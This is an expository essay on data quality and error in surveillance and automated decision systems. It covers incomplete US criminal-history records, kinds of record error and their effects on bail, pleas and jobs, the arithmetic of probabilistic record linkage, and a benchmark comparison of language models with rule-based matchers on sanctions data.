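# Data quality and error in surveillance and automated decision systems

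## The assumption that surveillance systems work as designed

Governments, police forces, lenders and landlords keep records on people and consult them when deciding whom to arrest, pay, lend to or turn away. A surveillance system is an organised way of collecting such records and picking people out of them. An automated decision system also uses a computer rule to settle, or nearly settle, what happens to those people. Both depend on data quality, meaning how complete, correct, current and unambiguous a record is for the decision at hand.

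In the United States, public argument about these systems began in the mid-1960s, when the federal government considered building a national data center. Its stated purpose was economic and social research, according to Clarke (1988), who coined the term "dataveillance" for monitoring people through their records. Worries about what else officials might do with the files ended the plan. Meanwhile, the FBI opened its National Crime Information Center in 1967, a computer network that police use to look up stolen cars and wanted persons, and added a file of criminal histories in 1971 (Office of Technology Assessment, *A Preliminary Assessment of the National Crime Information Center*, 1978). By the end of the 1970s, welfare agencies had adopted computer matching, the comparison of two or more files of personal records to find people who appear in more than one file or are missing from one.

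Much of the argument about surveillance systems, among supporters and critics alike, rested on the seldom-stated assumption that the systems work as their designers intend. This means that the file belongs to the right person and is accurate, that the rule picks out the people the agency is looking for, and that the official who gets the result understands it. People who accept this assumption expect efficiency if they like the agency and tyranny if they fear it. If the assumption is false, both expectations need revising, though it isn't obvious in which direction. The same applies to current forecasts that AI will give a government close control over its population.

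### What writers on data banks took for granted

The assumption is clearest in a scenario by the sociologist James Rule, whose *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* appeared in the early 1970s. Rule imagined a "central clearing house" for mass surveillance. Every major agency would help every other without limit, so that "the client's contact with one would have the effect of contact with all" (quoted in Clarke). No agency would grant a person anything while they had an open dispute with another agency.

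For a tax dispute to block a driving licence, the tax office has to be right that there is a dispute, and the licensing office has to know that the two files concern the same man. The same kind of accuracy would be needed for every agency and every client. Rule said only that one could *imagine* such a system with the technology and organisation of the day. Clarke cites the passage as a claim that the potential had already arrived, which seems too strong. But in *The Electronic Eye*, the sociologist David Lyon also takes Rule to hold that the only limits on a "total surveillance society" are the available "surveillance capacities", and adds that information technology has increased those capacities massively. Accuracy may count as one of these capacities, but it would be an odd one, since more storage and faster lines do not by themselves make an entry true.

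Arthur Miller, a law professor who wrote the *Atlantic*'s November 1967 cover story on the proposed data center, was less trusting. Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014) credits him with worrying about the mistakes of surveillance as well as its abuse. The published description of Miller's *The Assault on Privacy* (1971) locates the danger in data "indiscriminately collected, carelessly verified, and stupidly or malevolently utilized". Careless verification is a way for a system to fail, whereas a malevolent official presumably needs the system to work at least well enough to find his enemies.

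*Information Systems in Management Science* describes two reassuring beliefs that its author, a management scientist, held before Miller's book unsettled him. The first was that accurate records protect a person as much as they threaten him, because better information leads to better decisions. The second was that agencies that collected too much data would be unable to manage it, so its sheer volume would shield the individual. These beliefs conflict, because the first depends on the system working and the second on its breaking down.

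Hardly anyone had data to test this assumption. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, reported in 1978 that little was known about how officials used criminal histories, and even less about whether the histories were complete, accurate and current. It expected computers to remove some of the errors in paper files, but also to increase the exchange of records and therefore the harm a bad record could do. According to *Dossier Society*, a Los Angeles Times investigation from the mid-1980s, a later report from the same office found that only 13 percent of government agencies audited their electronic records for completeness and accuracy.

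The article shares its title with a book by Kenneth Laudon, a sociologist at New York University who did check the files. Laudon's *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* examines the American criminal-record system, and he judged about half of the FBI's computerised histories inaccurate or incomplete. "No one's managing the data," he told the Los Angeles Times. Despite these errors, he considered the system powerful. He told the same newspaper that it amounted to a concentration of federal power without peacetime precedent, and that employers who used it to screen applicants had a blacklist far more powerful than those of the McCarthy era.

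### From event to correction

An invented example of a single record shows how both could be true. Police arrest Joan Pruitt, who is nineteen, after a fight outside a bar, and a prosecutor drops the charge a month later. Twelve years later, she applies to drive a school bus.

First, an officer writes up the arrest and a clerk types it into a file that becomes Pruitt's criminal-history record, or rap sheet. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests and the disposition of each, meaning its outcome, such as dismissal, acquittal or conviction. The prosecutor's office has to send Pruitt's disposition separately, weeks after the police have finished their work on the case.

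The next step is to decide which records refer to the same person, which is called entity resolution or record linkage. The school district submits Pruitt's name and date of birth, and a computer looks for entries that belong to her. Clarke describes identification by name and birth date as highly ambiguous, which is why agencies used matching routines that list the most likely candidates first. The district might instead hire a firm that combines her linked arrest, driving and eviction records into one profile, which is called data fusion.

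Suppose the district then applies a rule that flags any arrest for violence in the past fifteen years. Pruitt's record comes up as a hit, meaning a record that a search or match singles out for attention. If someone later checks the hit and finds it correct, it is called a verified hit.

The personnel officer now has to decide, with thirty applicants and a printout in front of her. She could telephone the county and ask how the case ended. Police who got a hit in the FBI network's files on wanted persons and stolen property had to confirm it with the agency that had entered the record. No such rule applies to the personnel officer, and she rejects Pruitt.

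Finally, Pruitt may seek redress, the procedures by which a person can see, challenge and correct a record or a decision based on it. She first has to learn that a record was the reason for the decision. Then she has to get the prosecutor to send the disposition and the state to add it. After that she must contact any firm that bought a copy of the old file to have it corrected, and by then someone else has the bus-driving job.

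### Six kinds of error

Things can go wrong at each of these steps, and the word "inaccurate" is too general to distinguish the problems. Most of the examples below are real cases that the Los Angeles Times collected.

A record can be missing. The immigration service built a computer file of legal immigrants so that welfare offices could check applicants against it. An official conceded in court that staff had yet to enter 6.2 million records, and that another 1.4 million arrived each year. If an immigrant's papers were in that backlog, a welfare clerk checking the file would see someone who appeared to have no right to aid.

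Records can also be wrong. Police in South Carolina entered an incorrect vehicle identification number in a stolen-car report, and as a result police in Iowa arrested Mary Sanchez-Jones and impounded her car. They apologised and released her, but the false report stayed in the national file for almost another month.

A record that was once true can be *out of date*. Suppose Pruitt had missed a court date over a traffic fine, and a judge had issued a warrant for her arrest. She then pays the fine, and the judge cancels the warrant, but no one removes it from the police computer. The next officer who stops her car will arrest her on the cancelled warrant.

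An *ambiguous* record can be read in more than one way. If the entry for Pruitt's arrest ends in "dismissed", the prosecutor may have had no evidence, or may have dropped a sound case because Pruitt agreed to take an anger management course. An employer would care which of these happened but cannot tell from the record.

An accurate record can be linked to the wrong person. Landlords in Los Angeles kept turning down Lucky Kellener because a tenant-screening data bank had linked his brother's eviction to him.

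Finally, a record can be correct but misread. Massachusetts compared its welfare rolls with bank records and cut off people who seemed to have too much money. Some were elderly people whose savings were frozen in trust accounts to pay for their burials. The balances were accurate, but officials wrongly treated them as money the recipients could live on.

Cleaning up a file will not fix this last kind of error, and whether the others count as errors depends partly on who is using the file. Pruitt's arrest entry, which lacks a disposition, is good enough for a detective looking for people who were outside the bar that night but defective for an employer. The definition of data quality therefore refers to a decision.

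### False flags and missed people

Two terms describe the errors a rule can make when sorting people. A *false positive* is a person the system flags who does not have the property it is meant to detect. A *false negative* is a person who has that property but whom the system does not flag.

Whether a flag is a false positive depends on which property the agency is looking for. Pruitt is a true positive if the school district is looking for people with an arrest for violence, but a false positive if it is looking for people who would endanger children, assuming she would not. Agencies tend to search for facts like arrests because they can look them up, though they care about the danger a person poses. In 1978, only twelve states and the federal government were supplying criminal histories to the FBI's computer file, so a check of that file could also produce a false negative by missing an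 applicant's serious conviction in another state.

The *base rate* is the share of the searched population that has the property sought. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have it. Allan Rodgers, who sued Massachusetts over its bank match, said that the computer was wrong in 70 percent of the cases in which officials ended someone's aid. If he was right, precision among those cases was 30 percent. When the base rate is very low, even a rule that seldom misjudges anyone can flag mostly the wrong people, because people without the property far outnumber those with it.

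### Three claims about error and power

People who point out that surveillance systems make mistakes may be claiming that error limits control, that it harms individuals without limiting control, or that it adds to the power of those who run the system. These three claims have different consequences and need different evidence. "Control" can be understood here through Rule's definition of surveillance as systematic attention to whether people obey rules, who does not, and how to find and sanction those who don't.

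An agency that cannot trust its files cannot reliably find or punish the people it wants. Representative Frank Horton told the 1966–67 hearings on the national data center that information about a person was "scattered in little bits and pieces", often impossible to retrieve, and that this scattering protected privacy in practice. Twenty years later Clarke thought a network of separate files could do the work of one central data bank under three conditions. Two already held, but the third did not, because organisations still had trouble reliably identifying people and attaching the right data to them. Robert Ellis Smith, who published the *Privacy Journal*, warned of "data saturation", in which agencies collect so much data to fight waste that the volume itself creates new waste.

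Evidence for this claim would have to show that the system failed the agency, through wanted people it missed, staff hours spent chasing false hits, or officials who stopped consulting it. Colorado's trial of the immigration file is a fair example, since it found 17 illegal immigrants in a year and cost more than it saved. The withdrawal of New York and Pennsylvania from the FBI's criminal-history file in 1974 is weaker evidence, because they left over the cost of updating duplicate records. A high error rate is not enough either, since an agency may still get what it wants. Richard Kusserow, inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, defended matching by pointing to $7.5 million that one program had recovered in Social Security checks mailed to dead people. The protection also may not last, because Clarke's third condition was partly a technical obstacle that people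 could work to remove.

The second claim is that errors hurt people but leave control roughly unchanged. Police arrested Terry Rogan of Michigan five times in three years on suspicion of murder and robbery, after a man with his stolen wallet went on a crime spree in California. Rogan had to sue the Los Angeles police to get the warrant information corrected. The FBI's network continued to receive nearly 400,000 requests a day. Establishing the claim requires evidence of how many people were harmed and how badly, as well as evidence that the errors did not make the agency worse at its job. Lawsuits and newspapers provide plenty of evidence of harm but little about the agency's performance, which is uncertain in Rogan's case because police had the wrong man each time they arrested him.

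The third claim, that error adds to the operators' power, is plausible because the person wrongly flagged has to do the work of correcting the error. Massachusetts found $11,000 in a bank account that seemed to belong to Raulinea Howard, and stopped her welfare payments while it waited for her to explain. She had never heard of the account, and had to ask her social worker for its number and then search bank branches around Boston until she found that it belonged to someone with a similar Social Security number. Rodgers objected that the procedure left the victim to prove the computer's mistake.

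A different argument for the third claim is that people change their behavior because they believe they may be watched. Lyon draws on the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1791 design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking, and so have to behave as if one always is. Gary Marx, another sociologist, writes in *The Iron Fist and the Velvet Glove* of publicity campaigns that create "the impression of police omnipresence and omnipotence". If that impression is enough to change behavior, the accuracy of the files matters much less. How people respond to *known* errors is harder to guess. Some will become more timid, since anyone might be next, while others may see no point in obeying if it doesn't keep them off the list.

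Relevant evidence includes whether falsely flagged people pay, drop their claims or stay away about as often as correctly flagged people, how many contest the flag, and how many of those win. It also includes whether officials who know the error rate keep the system running. But this evidence may show only that a system has both power and errors, which is compatible with the second claim. A better test is whether fixing the errors would reduce the agency's power over people. If it would, the third claim is right. If the agency would keep just as much power, the errors were adding nothing to it.

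Whether a surveillance system works depends on what the agency is trying to do. Federal immigration officials relied on faulty data to reject hundreds of Haitian farm workers in Florida who had applied for emergency unemployment pay, and revoked their work permits. The officials failed at their official task of separating eligible applicants from ineligible ones, but an agency that wanted only to spend less, or to discourage immigrants from applying, would have counted the same rejections as a success.

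## How criminal-history records became incomplete and wrong

Joan Pruitt's record showed an arrest with no outcome, the most common serious defect in American criminal histories of the 1970s and 1980s. This defect could occur without a typing error because each rap sheet depended on several offices, most of which could do their own jobs well without contributing to it.

### How officials put a rap sheet together

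*Due Process Versus Data Processing* (1980), a study of New York by the law professors Doernberg and Zeigler, gives the fullest account. The arresting officer chose the charges and sent them, with the person's fingerprints, to the state's central repository of criminal records, the Division of Criminal Justice Services. A prosecutor then filed formal charges, which were less serious than the officer's in roughly a fifth of felony arrests. The rap sheet had no place for the prosecutor's charges and continued to show the officer's. The court might not finish the case until months later, and someone there had to report the result. The FBI kept a second set of files, compiled from state and local agencies' submissions. By 1980 its Identification Division held about 170 million sets of fingerprints from more than 63 million people.

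*Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems* presents such systems as a way for independent organisations to coordinate their actions. That independence left gaps in criminal-history records, because a court could decide a case without reporting the outcome to the repository. According to Belair's *Data Quality of Criminal History Records* (1985), a study for the Justice Department, the repository seldom had the legal authority or the money to make the court report. The FBI held that state and local agencies were responsible for sending outcomes in all but federal cases.

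In 1983, auditors in Illinois reviewed about 1.24 million arrests in the state's computer file and found that nearly 59 percent had no recorded outcome. Police who released people without charge and didn't report it might account for as many as 30,000 of these gaps, and prosecutors who decided not to file charges might account for another 75,000. Together, these make up only about a seventh of the missing outcomes. Many of the others had reached the state repository, but the computer accepted entries only in chronological order, from arrest to prosecutor's charges to court outcome to prison record. If the prosecutor's form never arrived, clerks could not enter the court outcome.

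To fix this, federal regulations required agencies to report outcomes to the state repository within 90 days and states to audit their files every year. Agencies and states had until the end of 1977 to comply, or they faced fines of up to $10,000 and the loss of federal money. Late that year the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, surveyed eighteen states and found that seven had a formal system for reporting outcomes and that apparently none had carried out an annual audit. The Justice Department fined no one. It extended the compliance deadline, and dropped it altogether for the requirement that records be complete and accurate.

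### The Tatum audit

Before they became professors, Doernberg and Zeigler worked for the Legal Aid Society, which represented about 85 percent of defendants in New York City's criminal court. They sued the state repository over its records in a class action, *Tatum v. Rogers*. The agency had never audited its files, so they audited the files themselves.

A research team copied the rap sheets of 793 people due for arraignment in Manhattan on fifteen evenings in February and March 1977. (At an arraignment, a defendant first appears before a judge, who usually sets bail.) The team then searched the court's own files for all 2,741 New York arrests made since the start of 1973 that appeared on those sheets. The files gave a definite outcome for 2,210. Most of the others were still pending or had no docket number the team could find.

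Only 27 percent of the 2,210 entries gave the outcome completely and correctly, and 45 percent gave no outcome. In the rest, the rap sheet might record a conviction for attempting a crime without naming the crime, report a conviction when the court had dismissed the case, or list several charges when the defendant had pleaded guilty to one.

Delay seems to explain only some of the missing outcomes. Entries for older cases were better, but even among cases that the courts had closed in 1973 and 1974, only 44 percent were complete and correct. Outcomes seem to have arrived slowly for a few years and then stopped.

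The agency described its files as much more complete and accurate than the audit had found. It told Mitre that it reported 75 percent of outcomes, and it gave the federal government the same figure in 1975, four months after estimating in another document that it failed to report between a third and a half. Its commissioner, Frank Rogers, testified that his staff had told him inaccurate reporting occurred in less than 2 percent of cases. He may have meant only entries that gave a wrong outcome, but even so, about half of the entries with something in the outcome column were wrong, incomplete or ambiguous. Doernberg and Zeigler sent their results to one of Mitre's researchers, but Mitre's report used the agency's 75 percent figure and left out the audit.

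The audit has limitations too. Doernberg and Zeigler were lawyers for the plaintiffs. Belair calls their sample random, but they say it wasn't, because it came from night sessions in one borough and left out arrests before 1973 and arrests in other states. They argue that the older records were probably no better, and that the hour of someone's arraignment in 1977 could hardly affect how clerks had recorded an arrest in 1974. Both points seem right. Their estimate of the sampling error, about two percentage points, is probably too small, since many of the arrests belonged to the same people and the same courts may have handled them, but no plausible correction would be large enough to turn 27 percent into 75 percent.

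The FBI had even less evidence for its early figures. For years, its staff estimated how many outcome reports they received by measuring the height of the stack and assuming a fixed number of sheets per inch. The estimate varied with how hard someone pressed down on the stack and how thick the forms were that year. When the FBI checked in 1976, it found that this method had overestimated the reporting of outcomes by 19 percent. It then sampled 4,000 arrests that clerks had entered in 1974 and found that fewer than half had a recorded outcome by June 1976.

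### The national figures

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a fuller study of criminal-history files in 1982. It had asked officials in every state what share of court outcomes reached their repositories. The average answer was 66 percent, up from 65 percent in 1979, but eight states reported less than 25 percent and about twenty reported more than 75 percent.

These were the officials' own figures, and about three-quarters of the states had never audited the quality of their files. Without checking a file against court records, an official can count the blank entries but can't tell whether the others are right. New York's experience suggests that some officials had not counted the blanks either, and Doernberg and Zeigler's own mail survey supports this. Prosecutors and defence lawyers around the country estimated that about 43 percent of entries lacked an outcome, while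 the agencies that kept the files estimated 38 percent. The agencies also gave shorter estimates than the lawyers of how long outcomes took to arrive.

OTA's researchers therefore checked some records themselves. In the summer of 1979 they took 400 criminal histories from the outgoing mail of the FBI's Identification Division and 400 from the log of the FBI's computerised file. They picked one recent arrest from each history and asked the local prosecutor for its outcome. After excluding arrests that no one could verify, they had 168 from the mail and 165 from the log.

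Of the 168 mailed records, 43 were complete, accurate and unambiguous. Another 49 lacked an outcome that was more than 120 days old, and so past the federal deadline for reporting to the FBI. One of those outcomes dated from December 1964. In 34 records, the outcome, charge or sentence differed from the local record. The computerised file was better, with 74 of 165 records free of defects, but the defective 55 percent is still close to Laudon's estimate of about half.

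These samples are small, and around four in ten of the prosecutors never replied. No one knows whether their records were better or worse than the rest. The researchers also threw out arrests for which the local office could find no record, which probably made the files look better than they were. These were generally cases in which the police had dropped the charge before arraignment, often without telling the FBI. On the other hand, the samples came from records that the FBI was sending out, so they are a better guide to what users saw than a sample of everything in storage would have been.

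A few years later, the FBI gave a far lower error rate of 2.4 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (1985) reported that the bureau considered this not so bad for a crime computer that led to the capture of more than 70,000 wanted felons a year. Agencies queried the computer nearly 500,000 times a day, so it gave about 12,000 faulty answers daily if the errors fell evenly across the queries. The FBI's number and OTA's may both be right, because the computer also held files on stolen cars and wanted people, and the FBI may not have counted a blank outcome as an error. A rate like 2.4 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an error and what the total is.

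Reporting did improve in places. Nationally, the average share of outcomes reported was about 52 percent in 1970. Most of the gain over the next nine years came in states that had computerised, where the average reached 71 percent, compared with 50 percent in states that still used paper. Computers may explain only part of the difference, since a state willing to pay for one may also have been more willing to press its courts for outcomes. Illinois had a computer and was still missing most of its outcomes. The change within North Carolina is more encouraging, since its share rose from 26 percent in 1976, when it computerised, to 56 percent in 1981. A 1980 audit of New York found that the repository received 80 percent of outcomes from New York City, where courts now reported by terminal, and 61 percent from places that used the mail. That audit measured whether reports arrived, which is an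 easier test than whether the rap sheet was complete and correct. All of these measurements are more than forty years old, so they can't show how complete the files are today.

### Was an incomplete record still a useful pointer?

In response to such findings, police and prosecutors told OTA that everyone knew the records were often incomplete or wrong. They said a rap sheet was still very useful as a "pointer" to where the complete and accurate information could be found. On this view, a blank beside an arrest in Buffalo does no harm, because the reader knows to call Buffalo for the missing information.

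This defence is reasonable only when officials check the original record before they act. A detective with a week to spare has time to call and do this. In criminal trials, the rules of evidence in most jurisdictions excluded uncertified criminal histories, so anyone who wanted to use a prior conviction had to get a certified record of it.

In 1976, a bureau in the Manhattan district attorney's office reviewed some 23,000 felony arrests and sorted them into tracks, from immediate presentation to a grand jury down to dismissal. Prior record weighed heavily in the tracks that received 83 percent of these cases. The bureau took that record from the state's rap sheets, which it did not try to verify or update. Richard Lowe, who ran the office's trial division, testified that when an entry showed no outcome, his staff assumed that for the most part there had been some convictions, or else looked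 for a pattern in the arrests. He conceded that this might amount to reasoning that "where there is smoke, there is fire".

In the Tatum audit, a guess that a blank entry hid a conviction would usually have been correct. Of the 1,012 blank entries, 72 percent concealed an outcome unfavourable to the defendant, nearly always a conviction. Most prosecutors and defence lawyers in the national survey believed that blanks hid dismissals at least as often as convictions, but they were giving impressions, whereas the audit was based on court files. Filling in every blank would therefore have revealed more convictions than favourable outcomes.

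Anyone who took a blank beside an arrest to mean a conviction was much more likely to be wrong about the offence than about whether the person had been convicted. In New York, courts dismissed the case or acquitted the defendant in 47 percent of arrests for class C felonies, the third most serious of the state's five felony grades. In another 48 percent, they convicted the defendant only of a misdemeanour or a petty violation. They convicted the defendant of a class C felony in 1 percent. Reading a blank beside a class C arrest as a class C conviction was therefore almost certain to be wrong, and it usually exaggerated the person's record even when there had been a conviction.

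Missing outcomes harmed defendants most clearly in a points system that the same office used to pick out "career criminals" for more vigorous prosecution. A man with three old felony arrests, all dismissed, got no points for them if his rap sheet recorded the dismissals, but 5 of the 35 points needed to put him in the program if it left the outcomes blank. In a companion program for major felonies, an arrest for a violent crime with no recorded outcome counted for 5 points, more than the 3 for a misdemeanour conviction. Blanks sometimes helped defendants too, since a felony conviction was worth 8 points and leaving it off the record might lower the score. Staff in neither program checked the entries before adding up the points.

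Defence lawyers had good reason to look up the outcomes of their clients' earlier cases, but not the time. Jo Ann Ferdinand, a Legal Aid attorney, testified that finding a single outcome took her out of the courtroom for 15 to 20 minutes to stand in line at a clerk's office that would look up only one case per request. She had once been able to search the books herself at night. Then the court moved its records to a computer she wasn't allowed to use, and no one was on duty at night to search it for her. Nationally, almost 63 percent of defence offices said they could not investigate a client's record before the first bail hearing. In Manhattan, 41 percent of the audited cases ended in that same session with a guilty plea and 27 percent with a dismissal, so most were over before anyone could have called Buffalo.

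OTA's own study was in effect a test of the pointer under good conditions. Its researchers worked for Congress and had no judge's deadline to meet, yet they got no answer for more than a third of the arrests they asked about. Of the 257 arrests from the computerised file that did get an answer, the local office could find no record for 55. OTA explained that this usually meant the police had dropped the charge early on, so the pointer led to no local record for people whom no court had ever tried.

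Another defence is that an arrest may be informative even if nobody looks up its outcome. Doernberg and Zeigler cite a 1975 study of Washington defendants in which the number of earlier arrests helped predict whether police would arrest a person again. If the aim is to predict arrests, the missing outcomes may matter less than they seem to. But police watch people with arrest records more closely and are more likely to arrest them, so a record partly causes the later arrests it predicts. The study can't separate this effect from a greater tendency to commit crimes.

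### Bail, pleas and jobs

Judges used rap sheets to set bail, and many gave weight to arrests that had not led to a conviction. In the national survey, almost 70 percent of defence offices said that such entries seemed to affect bail. The federal court in *Tatum* concluded that incomplete and inaccurate rap sheets often led to higher bail than judges would otherwise have set. Legal Aid's clients could seldom pay more than a nominal sum, so higher bail often kept them in jail.

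This evidence is testimony and opinion. No one compared the bail that judges set for similar defendants with and without gaps in their records. The direction of the effect is still plausible. If officials treated a blank as a probable conviction, filling it in with a minor conviction would have made little difference or helped the defendant, and filling it in with a dismissal would have helped more.

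Complete records would not have removed the problem, though. Harold Rothwax, a New York judge, said he gave some weight even to dismissed arrests, because a court might have dismissed the case over an illegal search when the defendant was clearly guilty. In the survey of prosecutors, 57 percent said they pursued a defendant more vigorously if the rap sheet showed arrests without outcomes than if it showed no arrests. When the rap sheet showed that the arrests had ended in dismissal or acquittal, 41 percent still did. The 16-point difference roughly indicates how much a complete entry helped an innocent person, but better records would not have changed how the 41 percent acted.

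Prosecutors also consulted rap sheets when deciding whether to accept a plea to a lesser charge. If a defendant pleaded guilty at the first hearing, the plea was based on the record as it stood that night. His lawyer might learn a week later that an old robbery arrest had ended in acquittal, but the prosecutor had already agreed to the plea without knowing the outcome of that arrest.

Employers were even less likely to read these records correctly, and many employers used them. According to OTA figures that Belair reports, 53 percent of requests to the FBI's Identification Division came from outside criminal justice, largely for federal jobs, security clearances and state licences. Federal rules barred the FBI from giving these users records of arrests more than a year old that had no recorded outcome and no active prosecution. That would have kept Pruitt's twelve-year-old arrest out of an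 FBI report to the school district, but a state could still release its own copy. By mid-1981, 37 states allowed public bodies outside criminal justice to see arrests without outcomes, and 27 allowed private organisations or individuals to do so. Florida processed about 37,000 private-sector checks in fiscal 1981, and its regular users included United Parcel Service and Jack's Cookie Company. No one knows how many real applicants lost work, as Pruitt did, because of a blank entry.

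The people in the files might have caught some of these errors, and 45 of 49 states had a procedure that let them see their records, but hardly anyone used it. More than half the states didn't count requests. Among those that did, Delaware had 110 in 1978, Oregon 44, Florida 12, Vermont 1 and Virginia none. Given the state of the records, people probably weren't staying away because they were satisfied with them, and only 32 states told the public that the right existed. When someone challenged an FBI entry, the FBI forwarded the complaint to the office that had supplied the entry. If that office didn't answer, the rules did not require the FBI to investigate.

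Meanwhile, the number of people using the records kept growing, and by 1985 some state repositories were getting more requests from outside criminal justice than from police, prosecutors and courts. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, gave much the same warning as OTA had in 1978 about the harm from wider circulation. Circulation also made the records harder to control, because once a state or local agency had copied an FBI record into its own file, officials often couldn't tell where the entry came from or which rules applied to it.

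## How records are linked to a person, with and without AI

A copied arrest record hurts Joan Pruitt only if someone decides it belongs to her. State repositories could compare fingerprints, but a school district or a landlord usually has only a name, a birth date and an address, and any of these may be mistyped, out of date or the same as a stranger's. Halbert Dunn, who gave record linkage its name in 1946, thought birth certificate numbers would solve the problem. Binette and Steorts (2020) note in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* that Social Security and passport numbers have partly done so, but many files lack such a number or have one that can't be shared, so whoever links them has to work with probabilities.

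### From separate files to one profile

The first step is to clean the records. Britain's Ministry of Justice wrote a free program called Splink to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation. Before comparing records, its staff put names into capitals, write every birth date in the same format and delete invalid postcodes, according to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*.

The ministry's magistrates' court file has 19.6 million records and its prison file has 2.2 million, which makes about 43 trillion possible pairs. That is far too many to compare, so linkage programs sort records into blocks and compare only records in the same block. A block might contain everyone born in a given year. If a clerk got Pruitt's birth year wrong in one file, her two records would fall into different blocks, so the program would never compare them and would treat her as two people.

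Within a block, the program compares records field by field. It can require exact agreement or accept near misses such as "Pruitt" and "Pruit". A Georgia law required voter registrations to match driver or Social Security records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research showing that the law could mainly affect non-white voters.

The program then scores each pair, links those that score high enough, and merges the linked records into one profile. Howard Newcombe and colleagues published the first computerised version in 1959, linking 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. They compared only records whose surnames had the same code for how they sound, such as "Ayad" and "Ayot". Their computer handled ten records a minute. It found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links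 were wrong.

### The match weight

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's scoring method into a formal theory, which Splink still uses. For each field, *m* is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement on the field adds log2(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

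An analyst who already has some correctly linked pairs can count to find *m*, the share of true pairs that agree on the field, and *u*, the share of false pairs that do, as in *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019). Here are invented but plausible values for Pruitt, and for a Joan Smith with the same history.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
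| Surname "Pruitt" | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −4.3 |
| Surname "Smith" | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00005 | +14.2 | −5.1 |
| Postcode | 0.70 | 0.001 | +9.5 | −1.7 |

Suppose the school district searches a state file of a million people, one of whom is Pruitt. Before the program compares any fields, the odds are about a million to one against any given record being hers. The Ministry of Justice includes these odds as a starting weight, log2(λ/(1 − λ)), where λ is the chance that two random records match. Here the weight is −19.9.

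The program finds a record with Pruitt's surname and birth date but a different postcode, because she has moved since her arrest. The total is 13.2 + 14.2 − 1.7 − 19.9, or 5.8, which gives odds of about 55 to 1 and a match probability of 98 percent. For Joan Smith, the same pattern gives a total slightly below zero and a probability of about 36 percent, because the file contains about 10,000 Smiths and, on average, 0.5 people among them other than her share her birth date. If the postcode had also agreed, even Smith's probability would have been above 99.9 percent.

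A program that gives every surname the same *u* would score the two women equally, and the score would be too high for Smith. The Ministry of Justice's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* describes a correction that gives common names less weight and rare names more. This correction can still go wrong if the program adjusts first names and surnames separately. "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name although neither name is especially common in the ministry's data, so adding the two weights overstates the evidence.

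Adding weights is valid only if the fields are independent, meaning that when two records belong to different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Twins break this assumption. If Pruitt had a twin sister at the same address, all three fields would agree, and the formula would give odds of about 129,000 to 1 that they were the same woman.

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds: the program links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and a clerk reviews the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen pair of error rates, no other rule sends fewer pairs to the clerk. The proof assumes that *m* and *u* are known, but in practice analysts estimate them using assumptions that usually don't hold. At the Ministry of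 Justice, matching is usually automatic, with no clerk to review uncertain pairs, though some of its systems show staff a list of possible matches to choose from.

### False merges and missed links

A false merge combines two people's records, and a missed link leaves one person's records separate. If the court spelled Pruitt's name "Prewitt", a missed link could keep the dismissal off her arrest record. A false merge could attribute someone else's conviction to her.

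Raising the threshold for a match reduces false merges but increases missed links. In 1968, Benjamin Tepping proposed assigning a loss to each mistake and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. This is sensible, but the agency linking the records would presumably count its own losses. A bank can be fined for missing a sanctioned customer, but much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the innocent customer with a similar name.

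One false match can lead to others. If record A matches B and B matches C, linkage programs often link A to C as well. This would be safe if every match were correct, but matches are guesses. Suppose A is Joan Pruitt's driving record, C belongs to a Jane Pruitt who is eighteen years older, and B is an eviction notice for "J. Pruitt" with no birth date. B resembles both A and C, so the program may join all three, even though the birth dates show that A and C belong to different women. If Joan's profile already had ten records and Jane's had eight, this mistake would create 80 wrong pairings between them. The merged profile, which credit bureaus call a mixed file, would also contain two birth dates and two sets of addresses, so later records about either woman would seem to fit it.

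When an analyst merges two records, the system may merge others that no one has reviewed. OpenSanctions combines 293 public sources on sanctioned people, politicians and companies, and its analysts decide which entries refer to the same person or firm. When they merge two entries for a person, the system automatically merges matching records of the offices that person held. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) published 755,540 of the resulting pairs, a third of which came from these automatic merges. Presumably most were right, but if an analyst mistook two politicians for the same person, the system would have wrongly merged records of their offices too.

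Missed links don't spread in this way, and a third record that matches both halves of a split profile may even join them. Staff at the Ministry of Justice can override a wrong link so that Splink doesn't make it again, but someone has to notice it first. The ministry has no definitive record of which links are correct, so it has people label samples of record pairs by hand, and the results vary with who does the labelling.

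### What language models achieve

Smith and colleagues compared OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher with language models. On F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found), the rules scored 91.3 percent and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 99.0 percent. The rules wrongly joined about 60 percent of the pairs that were different people or organisations, while GPT-4o joined about 4 percent. OpenSanctions had set its threshold low so that analysts would see nearly every possible match. But the rules also gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on a Pakistani list who were both called Khalid Mehmood but had different fathers and national identity numbers.

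These scores are inflated for all the matchers because 77 percent of the test pairs were true matches. Answering "same" every time would have scored 87 percent. If only one candidate pair in ten were a true match and GPT-4o's two error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of its links would be wrong. The difficulty of the records seems to matter at least as much as the choice of matcher. Newcombe's 1959 results work out to an F1 of about 98.8 percent, on records that gave both spouses' surnames.

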